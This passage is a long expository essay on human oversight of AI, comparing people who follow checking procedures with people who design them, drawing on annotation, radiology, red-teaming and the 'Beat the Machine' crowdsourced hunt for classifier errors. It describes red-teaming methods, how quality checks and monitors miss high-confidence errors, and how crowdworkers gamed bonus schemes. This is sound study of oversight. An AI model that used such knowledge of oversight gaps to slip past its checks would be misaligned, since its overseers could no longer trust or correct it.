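# People who follow AI oversight procedures and people who write them: who catches unforeseen failures

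## Who writes and who follows oversight procedures, and what falls outside them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to find and limit the harm an AI system might cause. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The work often consists of humble tasks, such as labelling the examples a model learns from, trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, and reading the alerts that come in once the public is using it.

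Most people who check AI systems follow a written procedure, usually written by someone else, that sets out what to check, how to check it and what to report. A procedure makes thousands of judgments consistent and lets an organisation review the checkers' work. But it also fixes in advance what counts as a fault, and AI systems can fail in ways that nobody listed. Evidence on how often people following a procedure catch such failures, and on whether people who design their own checks catch more, comes partly from AI and partly from older fields such as radiology, laboratory testing and auditing.

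### Annotation, red-teaming and monitoring

Annotation means attaching judgments to data, such as that a message is abusive or that one answer is better than another. As *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes, small groups of researchers and AI practitioners mostly develop the categories and instructions, and large numbers of workers, often low-paid or unpaid, apply them independently of one another. Google uses contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to rate answers from its chatbot Gemini. The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper account of one such rater. She received a prompt and two answers, chose the answer that best fitted the guidelines, and rated it by the guidelines it broke. She said that raters got as little information as possible and that the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone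 to apply them consistently. Android Authority, citing a TechCrunch investigation, reported one change in which raters who had been told to skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge, for example in coding or mathematics, were later instructed not to.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly to find its faults. The Gemini rater did a little of this, because she was occasionally instructed to stump the model. The organisers write the instructions and the testers carry them out. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, some using human testers and others AI, and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some don't define what counts as harmful, while others set out a taxonomy with criteria for every category. The instructions also differ in what they permit, with some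 listing forbidden actions and others telling the tester to disregard ethical constraints.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had to judge whether it broke company policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI later told the Canadian government in a letter that it looked for "credible and imminent planning" when deciding on referrals. It banned the account but did not refer it. The user went on to kill eight people and injure 27 in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account, and that leadership overruled some who recommended telling the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes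 the lawsuits that followed.

### Followers, designers and the faults nobody wrote down

GlobalLogic's raters are procedure followers, people who carry out checks that someone else specified. Whoever wrote their guidelines is a procedure designer, a person who decides what to check and how, and who can change the procedure.

These words describe roles, not ability. Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. Front-line radiologists interpret the tool's output, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for drift in the tool's performance. All of them may be highly trained. A senior radiologist is a follower while working through a list the hospital supplied, and becomes a designer when the hospital asks for a better list. Many jobs fall between the two roles, because discretion, the freedom to choose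 where to look, what to test or when to stop, comes in degrees. A red-teamer, for example, may have a fixed target but a free choice of attack.

People who write oversight procedures tend to have other advantages that are easy to confuse with the role itself. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 "task designers", people in universities and companies who write labelling, moderation and red-teaming tasks for crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs through an online platform). Task designers know what the data are for and can rewrite a task that is going badly. Crowdworkers have few ways to send feedback to the person who posted a task. Platforms also score crowdworkers and use the scores to govern their access to tasks and pay, while scores for task designers are scarce. If designers catch more failures, the cause may be their information, pay, expertise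 or authority rather than the fact that they chose the checks. Only a comparison that holds those advantages constant and varies who chooses the checks can show whether choosing them makes a difference.

A failure outside the procedure is a real fault that the designers wrote no step, category or threshold to detect. They may not have thought of it, or they may have considered it and got it wrong, which is worse for the follower. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a document of more than 200 pages defining what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour in building and training its chatbots. Its legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the document. Global News, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that it permitted chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. A contractor who applied the document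 faithfully would have passed such a conversation, and a supervisor grading the contractor against it would have marked the answer correct. Meta removed the passages only after journalists at Reuters, who had no part in the procedure, asked about them.

A procedure that sends only a model's low-confidence answers to a person will miss unknown unknowns, which are cases the model gets wrong with high confidence.

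### Noticing, reporting and getting someone to act

To catch a failure, somebody has to notice it, report it and get it acted on. Escalation means passing an observation to someone with the authority to act, and a person can be good at noticing failures but have nowhere to escalate them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access is, roughly, being able to know what is going on, and causal power is being able to change it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, some reviewers had epistemic access but lacked causal power. OpenAI maintains that what it could see in June 2025 did not meet its threshold, and hindsight surely makes the account look more clear-cut than it did then. Still, reading the alerts more closely would not by itself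 have changed the outcome, because staff had read them and some had already recommended a referral.

An experiment with physicians shows people failing at an earlier stage. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and asked them to describe any abnormalities and name the next step in the patient's care. One report contained a sentence that did not belong there. For 46 physicians it was a normal finding from an eye examination, and 10 of them marked it. For the other 44 it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 marked it. Of the 43 who marked the sentence, only one mentioned contacting the radiology department. The setting was a teaching conference with no patient at risk, and follow-up in a clinic may well be better. But the form asked for a next step, and a stray examination finding could mean that two patients'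 records have been mixed up.

### The share of failures that people catch

A short formula keeps these pieces apart. Let *c* be the share of a system's real failures that the procedure covers, *p_in* the probability that people catch a covered failure, and *p_out* the probability that they catch one outside the procedure. The share of all failures caught, *D*, is then

D = c·p_in + (1−c)·p_out

The last term, *p_out*, is the probability that somebody notices the failure, times the probability that someone who notices it reports it, times the probability that a report leads to action.

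Take some numbers, which are purely illustrative. Suppose the procedure covers 80% of failures (c = 0.8) and people catch 90% of those (p_in = 0.9). Outside the procedure they notice 40%, report half of what they notice, and get action on half of what they report, so p_out = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. Then D = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a thousand failures that comes to:

| | Covered by the procedure | Outside it | All |
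|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Missed | 80 | 180 | 260 |

Only a fifth of the failures lie outside the procedure, yet they make up more than two thirds of the misses.

An organisation would have trouble seeing this from its own quality figures. Organisations often measure accuracy by slipping cases with known answers into the work (seeded test items, or "gold questions" in crowdwork). Whoever plants an item has to know the answer beforehand. If all the items come from failures that the procedure covers, the measured accuracy is 0.9, while the true share caught is 0.74. If coverage drops to *c* = 0.5, the true share falls to 0.5 but the measured accuracy is still 0.9. Estimating *c* itself is harder, since it would require counting the faults that nobody has thought of.

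In this formula, followers can raise *p_in* by checking more carefully and *p_out* by watching for oddities and reporting them, but only designers can change *c*. With the numbers above, extending coverage from 0.8 to 0.9 raises D to 0.82, the same as if followers caught every failure the procedure already covers. Perfect noticing outside the procedure, with no change in reporting and action, raises D only to 0.77. Leaving noticing at 0.4 but ensuring that every observation is reported and acted on raises it to 0.80. Other inputs would change the ranking, but if three quarters of what people notice is never reported or acted on, most of the benefit of better noticing is lost.

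The formula simplifies by counting every failure equally, whether trivial or fatal, and by ignoring false alarms. Radiologists argue at length about false alarms, as *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* recounts, because many unexpected findings turn out to need no action and reporting them can lead to needless worry and treatment.

### Why a search task narrows attention

The figure of 0.4 for noticing was invented, but psychologists have measured how often people overlook things their task did not mention. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) summarises a famous demonstration in which viewers counted the passes made by players in white shirts, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

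Telling people to look for one kind of thing makes them more likely to notice unexpected things that resemble it and somewhat less likely to notice others. When people track black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones, they notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. When they track the white shapes instead, they notice the light grey shape more often.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, tested this on experts. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can indicate cancer. They had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Afterwards they asked increasingly specific questions about what the radiologists had noticed. Twenty of the 24 (83%) had missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those had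 looked straight at it. In a second study, all 25 people without medical training missed it too. The radiologists were experts, but they were in the follower's role because the experimenters had decided what they should search for.

"Missed" here means "did not report seeing", and people may see something without reporting it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, participants compared the arms of a briefly flashed cross, and on the last trial a red line also appeared. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no, but 63.6% of those people then correctly chose which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Further experiments, in which some participants were shown no extra line, found that people were generally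 biased towards answering "no". Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may doubt whether what they saw counts as unusual, or fear that mentioning it will make them look inattentive to the assigned task. A worker whose pay depends on following instructions could easily have the same fear. However, noticing a flashed line is very different from reading a CT scan, and the above-chance result applies to the group and does not show that any particular person saw the line.

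A more damaging complaint is that the gorilla is not a clinically relevant fault. A radiologist who filters it out may be doing the job well and might still spot a real tumour at once, because radiologists are trained to detect, and expected to report, findings other than the one they were asked to look for.

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested that possibility. They asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm. The final scan, from a real patient, also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about thirty times the size of the smallest nodules. Thirty-three of the 50 (66%) did not report the mass and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes. A different group of 30 radiologists then saw the same scan with a checklist of possible abnormalities, including a breast mass. One missed the mass and three missed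 the lymph nodes.

That answers most of the complaint, but with only a single scan, and the second group worked online, on their own devices, with two cases instead of seven. The list also named the mass. In the terms of the formula, the second group shows what happens when a designer moves a fault inside the procedure. It doesn't show how radiologists would have done if they had been free to choose what to examine. A later study from Williams's group, which Hults and colleagues review, comes a little closer to testing that. Radiologists learned that a patient was a liver donor or a kidney donor, which pointed them to one organ, but they were asked to report any concerning region. They found only 44% of the abnormalities overall, so a broad instruction doesn't guarantee a good search. They searched the expected organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities there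 than in the other organ.

In the breast-mass experiment, skill at the assigned task did not help radiologists notice the mass either. Those who saw it had found 59.7% of the nodules on average, and those who missed it had found 57.7%, so a supervisor could have learned almost nothing from nodule scores about who would notice the mass. Years of experience also made no detectable difference.

Elsewhere the evidence on expertise is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues cite, about 58% of police trainees overlooked a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found the opposite with fingerprint analysts, who judge whether two prints came from the same source. When a large gorilla spanned almost the whole print, only 2 of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices, although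 the analysts looked for twice as long and matched prints far more accurately. This difference is not significant unless people who mentioned the gorilla only when questioned count as having noticed it. With a small gorilla at the edge of the print, the two groups did not differ significantly. Robson and Tangen had blended the large gorilla into the print as thickened ridges, which analysts learn to look past because finger pressure varies from one print to the next.

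## Annotation by crowdworkers and the limits of their quality checks

The researchers who hid a gorilla in a CT scan knew what they had hidden, but an organisation that buys labels doesn't know the right answer to most of them, so it has to judge the work by indirect signs. The annotation procedure is usually a guideline that lists the permitted labels, defines them and gives some examples. Whoever writes the guideline tends to choose the quality checks as well, and the usual checks mostly measure how closely workers follow it.

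### How projects check the labels

To create gold questions, the designers ask experts to label a few items, mix these unmarked into the ordinary work, and compare each worker's answers with the experts'. A worker who falls below the pass mark may get a warning, lose access to the task or go unpaid. This check is imprecise when there are few gold questions. If there are 20 and the pass mark is 16, a worker who is right 80% of the time will fail more than a third of the time by chance.

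An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right, such as a line telling the worker to choose the third option. It catches bots and people who click without reading, but it doesn't test whether the annotation guideline makes sense.

Many projects also send each item to several workers and keep the majority's answer. Suppose three annotators work independently and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, and five annotators would raise that to 94.2%.

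Finally, the project works out how often annotators gave the same label. Raw agreement flatters some tasks, because two people who call nearly every message harmless will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a widely used score, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 messages. If each marks half the messages as abusive, chance would produce 50% agreement, so κ is 0.8. If each marks only a tenth as abusive, chance would produce 82% agreement, and κ drops to 0.44.

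### When everyone agrees on the wrong label

The figure of 89.6% assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but a gap in the guideline can lead them all to make the same one. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), the head of research at an automotive supplier described a category list with no trams, because the list came from the United States. If three annotators could label a tram only as "car", "truck" or "bus", and all three picked "bus", the label would be wrong even though the majority vote was unanimous and agreement was perfect.

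Suppose that 10% of items have no correct category, that everyone gets those items wrong, and that annotators are otherwise right 80% of the time. More annotators then help only up to a point:

| Annotators per item | Majority right, no gap | Majority right, 10% of items in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 90% |

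Gold questions would expose the trams only if a gold item showed one and the expert who labelled it departed from the guideline instead of writing "bus" like everyone else. If 2% of the images contain trams and the designers draw 20 gold items at random, there is a two-thirds chance that none of them shows a tram. That chance is higher still if the designers pick clear textbook cases, as they have good reason to do.

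People who run annotation projects know many of these limits. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Two interviewees pointed out that gold labels will systematically miss faults if they don't represent the underlying concept. Several acknowledged that high agreement among annotators doesn't imply correct labels, but they pursued it anyway because outsiders would not otherwise accept their data as valid.

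One of the ten interviewees worked on a team marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupt one another, and the researchers couldn't settle whether an interrupted exchange should count once or three times. They decided to label longer passages, expecting this to raise agreement. Agreement improved, but it had become a goal in itself, and the labels lost information that mattered. A claim about a woman's sexual behaviour that came up three times in one passage now counted once, although, as the interviewee noted, hearing something repeatedly affects a listener more than hearing it once. She had been both an annotator and a manager, so she could see the loss and, unlike most crowdworkers, had a say in whether to accept it.

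Harvey and colleagues distinguish several causes of low agreement: a worker may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may have been ambiguous, the item may have lacked necessary information, or the answer may have depended on personal values. Retraining or removing workers helps only with the first. They cite research by Zhang and colleagues finding that managers often treat every low-agreement label as a worker's error and reject the work of large numbers of annotators without paying them. This is unfair, and it gives workers a reason to guess what everyone else will answer, which would make later gaps in the instructions harder to detect.

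### Errors that survive a second reader

Quality checks can also miss the kinds of faults they were designed to catch. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a rubric for judging dataset quality, which specialists applied to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One expert labelled each paper and a second reviewed the labels to correct mistakes. The researchers later re-annotated 100 of the resulting data points using output from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that 26% were still wrong. If those 100 were a random sample, the error rate across all the data points is probably between 18% and 35%.

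These annotators were experts, not crowdworkers, and the procedure covered most of what they missed. A substantial portion of the errors came from recording human-written annotations as an AI model's work, a distinction the rubric explicitly asked about. The annotators also tended to overlook fine details in long papers. In the earlier formula, these misses lower *p_in*, the probability of catching a covered fault. A second reader who starts from a colleague's answer may simply accept it, so the second reading isn't an independent check.

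### How examples shape what workers produce

A guideline can also narrow what crowdworkers write without forbidding anything. Many tests of AI reading and reasoning consist of questions written by crowdworkers, whose instructions include a few sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected the instructions for 14 such datasets and looked for the most common wording in the samples. On average, 73% of the samples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the questions that crowdworkers then wrote.

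Quoref is a dataset meant to test whether a model can work out who or what a phrase refers to. For this dataset, 36% of the sample questions and nearly 60% of the workers' questions asked for the name of a person or thing, although the task is much broader and nobody had told the workers to ask only about names.

Parmar and colleagues tested whether people naturally ask such questions by having ten graduate students write questions for two of the datasets, using instructions with and without samples. For questions about how long an event lasts, "how long" appeared in 68% of those written with samples and 38% of those written without. For Quoref, the name pattern fell from 32% with samples to 8% without. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without samples. So natural habit explains some of the repetition, especially with "how long", but the samples add a lot. The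 group was small, and the students were not crowdworkers. The researchers also point out that nobody has a collection of naturally occurring questions to compare the datasets with.

The designers of these datasets wrote the sample questions and the crowdworkers imitated them, so a whole range of questions was never written. Outside researchers noticed the gap after the datasets had been published and widely used. An ordinary quality check would have passed each question the crowdworkers wrote, because each one was fine on its own.

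The narrowness matters for testing because the same instructions usually produced both the training questions and the test questions. Parmar and colleagues trained a model on only those questions in DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset, that followed the common pattern. It scored 75.7 out of 100 on test questions with that pattern and 31.8 on the others. Training on all the questions closed the gap for DROP, but across seven datasets smaller models still scored about 7% lower on questions outside the pattern, and larger ones about 3% lower. These models are very old, and the trend with size suggests that current ones would show a smaller gap. But even with a bigger model, the score doesn't measure performance on kinds of questions that are missing from both the training and test sets.

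Parmar and colleagues recommend making the samples more varied, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection of the questions collected so far, and watching for repeated wording during collection. Both are jobs for the designer, because a single crowdworker sees only their own questions and the samples, and can't know that thousands of other people are asking for names too. The same worry applies to red-teamers, whose instructions can steer them towards particular attacks.

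### Workers who notice but can't change anything

Trams are different, because any annotator in a city that has them would see that the list was incomplete. It then matters whether the annotator can tell someone. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes about annotation for perception systems, the software a car uses to recognise pedestrians, signs and other vehicles. Carmakers usually set the requirements, which pass through one or more suppliers before they reach the people drawing boxes around objects. One interviewee said that the instructions could be incomplete or altered by the time they arrived.

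Some guidelines were very long. An expert at an annotation company argued that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand what to do, and said the company often simplified its clients' guidelines. Long guidelines could still leave cases uncovered. Interviewees described guidelines that told annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians without properly defining relevance, and uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted. One said that nobody can write explicit guidelines for scenarios that are still unknown.

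Annotators' own observations would be most useful here, but interviewees reported that projects often lacked a way to collect them. In some projects, annotators had no way to flag unusual cases, and in some they couldn't ask for clarification. A quality expert called the missing feedback loop the most striking gap in the process, because teams couldn't adjust during annotation and repeated their mistakes. Annotators often didn't know what the data were for. According to a machine-learning expert at a supplier, they would say they could do better if they knew what the labels were supposed to train.

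All this evidence is testimony, largely from engineers, researchers and quality specialists speaking about annotators. Saeeda and colleagues counted how often interviewees raised each problem, not how often it led to a bad label. Still, people at different points in the supply chain gave similar accounts, and four practitioners who later reviewed the resulting list of 18 error types found it useful for tracing faults. The obstacles interviewees described also mostly concern information and escalation. Annotators could know the purpose of the data and have somewhere to send questions while still following procedures.

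Crowd teams doing more skilled work run into a related problem. A crowdwork workflow breaks a large goal into small tasks and fixes in advance who does what, and in what order. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six crowd teams using such workflows for web development. The workflows helped workers coordinate, since each could see what others expected. But in many cases they kept workers from adapting their plans when the work didn't go as the workflow's designers had imagined.

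The study has no matching set of teams that planned their own work, so it can't show that freedom would have produced better websites. Labelling also requires less coordination, because one worker's label rarely depends on another's, whereas a programmer may be stuck if the designer upstream has misunderstood the client. Still, workers in the study could have the skill to carry out a change but lack the discretion to make it, and the same can be true of labellers.

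### Using disagreement and flags to find gaps

One remedy is to treat disagreement as information about the guideline. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) built a system in which crowdworkers first label items independently, without a detailed guideline. When they disagree, they explain their answers, read one another's explanations, and sort the disputed items into categories they create. For images of vehicles, they might create a category for "runs on rails". The person who commissioned the labels then decides how each category should count, and can change that decision later without collecting new data.

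In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without a guideline, but it cost more than traditional crowd labelling. Versions that had workers collaborate were more accurate and cheaper than those that did not. This is the closest that the evidence in this section comes to showing that crowdworkers can do part of a designer's job, since they decide which distinctions exist. The commissioner still chooses the topic and draws the final boundary.

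Revolt can find a gap in the instructions only when annotators disagree. Suppose a different trio of annotators labels each tram, and each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing "bus". After five trams, at least one trio will almost certainly have disagreed. If that chance is 95%, five trams produce a disagreement only about half the time. The method is therefore good at finding gaps that make people hesitate, but poor at finding those that everyone resolves in the same way.

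A flag button lets a single annotator report a problem that nobody else has seen, whether or not annotators disagree. Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *URDUMMLU*, used one while building a test of AI models' knowledge in Urdu. They extracted 17,565 multiple-choice questions, without answer keys, from Pakistani school examinations and gave each question to two annotators who knew the subject. Besides choosing an answer, annotators could mark themselves unsure, flag a question as problematic, and suggest corrections to the wording, the options or the subject label. Free-text suggestions matter because the designer can't tell from a flag alone what is wrong with a question.

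The project dropped 1,247 questions, about 7%, because annotators flagged them, 243 because an annotator was unsure, and 1,611 because the two annotators chose different answers. The annotators also corrected 141 subject labels. Without the flag and the "unsure" option, they would have had to pick an answer to the 1,490 questions they had flagged or were unsure about, and some pairs would surely have picked the same one.

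Discarding a doubtful question from a benchmark is sensible, since thousands of others remain, but it doesn't explain why the question was flagged. If the flags clustered in one subject or type of question, dropping those questions would leave a gap in what the test covers. Discarding flagged questions also raises the agreement score. Tabassum and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 90% of questions, but that figure excludes every question they flagged or were unsure about. Of all the questions that entered annotation, 82% received two matching, unflagged answers. Both figures are correct, but the second is a better measure of how well the original questions suited the task.

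The project had no comparison group without a flag button, so its results don't show how many of the reported problems would otherwise have stayed hidden. Pay probably also affects how many problems workers report. A crowdworker earning a fixed amount per item loses money by stopping to write a note, unless the project pays for useful notes, as some projects do for finding a model's errors.

### Strict guidelines and annotators' own judgment

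Strict guidelines are still useful. Saeeda and colleagues heard many complaints about too little instruction. If one annotator labels a vehicle a van and another labels it a truck, the model is trained on contradictory data. An interviewee at a carmaker warned that underestimating the size of objects causes problems for collision avoidance, so a company can hardly leave size estimates to each annotator's judgment. Clear rules also protect workers, because a manager has less excuse for rejecting their work afterward.

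Consistency also makes mistakes easier to repair. If every annotator has labelled trams as buses, a designer who learns of the problem can search the items labelled as buses and relabel the trams. If annotators have improvised, the designer must also search trucks and whatever other categories seemed closest. However, inconsistent labels lower the agreement score, which may alert the designer to the problem. Consistent mistakes are harder to discover because they don't lower the score.

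Annotators' own judgment is most valuable where designers lack knowledge, such as in scenarios they couldn't foresee and so couldn't cover in the guidelines. It also has some value in tasks such as rating offensive language, where disagreement may reflect real differences between people that a majority vote would erase. But designers learn very little from this judgment if annotators express it only through their labels, for example by labeling trams as trucks without reporting that the guidelines don't cover trams.

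It is better, at least for tasks with a factual answer, to have annotators follow the guideline when they label and flag the cases where they think it is wrong. If the guideline requires trams to be labeled as buses, the annotator labels a tram as a bus and adds a note that it isn't one. This keeps the data uniform and tells someone who can change the categories about the problem, provided that person reads the flags.

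### AI annotators and the same guidelines

More and more projects use language models to label data, and gaps in the guidelines can affect their labels too. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the guidelines that human experts had used to mark disease names in medical abstracts. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found. GPT-4o scored 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the full guidelines. The score reached 0.50 when GPT-4o revised the guidelines after seeing its errors, and 0.58 when a human expert revised them.

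The human annotators had attended training sessions, where they learned conventions missing from the written guidelines. Kim and colleagues argue that the need for such training shows that the guidelines were deficient. For example, the dataset abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as "DM" because "MD" already stood for muscular dystrophy, but GPT-4o treated "MD" as the correct abbreviation. The expert's revision of the guidelines raised the score for two of the four kinds of disease mention and left a third unchanged, but the score for phrases that name two or more diseases together fell from 0.42 to 0.07.

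GPT-4o is far behind today's models, which would probably guess more of the unwritten conventions. But they could still only choose "car", "truck" or "bus" if those were the options. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees found that AI annotators made fewer errors than people but that the errors were harder to explain. In the dataset-rubric project, GPT-4.1 mini misclassified items in patterns similar to the human experts'. Majority voting offers less protection with AI annotators, because three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. But a designer can ask a model to flag every item that fits no category, and the model loses no pay by doing so.

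## Beat the Machine: paying crowdworkers to find unexpected errors

Even annotators with a flag button see only items that somebody else has chosen. In the experiment described in *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), crowdworkers chose the items themselves. The researchers had two classifiers, programs that sort web pages automatically, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Advertisers want such classifiers so that they can keep their advertisements off those pages. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, to search the web for pages that the classifiers would get wrong.

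### Why routine checks miss confident errors

A classifier attaches a confidence score to each answer. Attenberg and colleagues call high-confidence errors unknown unknowns, and low-confidence errors, where the score gives some warning, known unknowns. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. If all the dogs in a model's training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown, the model may learn to tell them apart by colour. It will then label every white dog "cat" with high confidence. Researchers choose the boundary between low and high confidence, and several later studies put it at 65%.

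Some errors come to light without any checking. A bank that misses a fraudulent card payment will usually hear from the customer, but nobody tells a company that its classifier has passed a page of hate speech. The company has to look, and missed pages are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and that the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page. A reviewer who reads 20,000 random pages can expect this:

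| | Classifier flags the page | Classifier passes the page | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

The reviewer finds one missed hate page while going through about 1,000 false alarms. Reading only the pages the classifier passed would avoid the false alarms, but the reviewer would still have to read nearly 19,000 pages to find that one, which is about four weeks of full-time work at 30 seconds a page. Unusual kinds of hate speech are rarer still. The researchers mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners, and say both are real cases.

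The standard remedy is stratified sampling. The company divides the confidence scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each. This finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes many more pages on which the classifier was unsure, but those errors are mostly known unknowns. With ten bands, only a tenth of the sample comes from the pages the classifier was most confident were harmless, and a missed hate page is still very hard to find among them.

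### How workers exploited the early versions

In the first version, workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each one that the classifier got wrong. A successful address could earn 250 times as much as an unsuccessful one. Nobody knew in advance which pages workers would submit, so gold questions couldn't be used to check the work, and the researchers had people they trusted judge the submissions. Judging took from a few minutes to a few hours, and meanwhile workers couldn't tell whether they were searching in the right places.

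The researchers then had the system classify each address immediately, show the worker the result and ask whether it was correct. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional bonus points, which became permanent once a judge confirmed the error. Workers soon found that the easiest way to earn the bonus was to submit harmless pages that the classifier had labeled hate speech, which outnumber missed hate pages 999 to 1 in the table above. Other workers submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong, regardless of the result.

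The workers who made random submissions were cheating, but those who submitted harmless pages had followed the instructions, which hadn't specified which errors mattered. The researchers noticed the problem and could fix it because they had designed the procedure. They split the work into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the system could now immediately reject any page that the classifier had clearly identified as hate speech, so workers no longer had any reason to claim that such a page was harmless.

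The last change made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its error. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier passed with nearly 100% confidence if a judge found hate speech on it, and less for an error made with 75% confidence. They also received a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right but was unsure about.

### What the workers found

For comparison, students inspected a stratified sample of pages for each classifier.

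| Classifier | Errors among pages in the stratified sample | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors workers found, or roughly one submission in 15, were severe, meaning the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence. The errors in the stratified sample were mostly near misses.

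Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had just collected unrelated oddities. They trained a new model on the pages the workers found, and it learned to tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones, so the pages had something in common. A model trained on the workers' pages did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and vice versa, so the two methods were finding different kinds of error. However, some of the consistency may come from the workers, since someone who discovers a type of page that earns 50 cents has reason to submit more like it.

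The percentages in the table are not directly comparable, because the students' figures count errors among all the pages they inspected, while the workers' count errors among the pages they chose to submit after seeing the classifier's answer. A worker who tried fifty pages and submitted four, one of them a real error, would score 25%. The figures therefore can't show that workers found more errors per hour or per dollar, although Attenberg and colleagues call their method more efficient. The paper also doesn't report how many workers took part or how many pages they submitted.

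The severe errors are more convincing. A routine sample would rarely contain a hate page that the classifier was certain was harmless, and untrained people found such pages when they were paid to look for them. But the workers also differed from the students in almost every other way. They had a different task, a large bonus for success, instant feedback and the whole web to search. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

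The workers did not design the procedure either. The researchers decided which topics and which direction of error counted, who judged the pages and how much to pay for each error. But the workers could choose where to look, and they had a reliable way to report what they found, because each page they submitted was itself a report and somebody read it. Most of the annotators in the previous section had neither that choice nor a reliable way to report.

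Attenberg and colleagues did not repair the classifier in the 2011 experiment. They left that as an open question and warned that training a model heavily on its worst mistakes can make it worse. After a fuller version of the study appeared in 2015, Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science about a new use of the idea, in which financial analysts invented cases of misconduct that a detection system might miss. Those analysts had considerable expertise, so we could infer little from their results about how ordinary crowdworkers would do.

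### A randomised test of the challenge

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write either ordinary questions about short Wikipedia passages or questions meant to fool a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Workers trying to fool the model also saw how it did and earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

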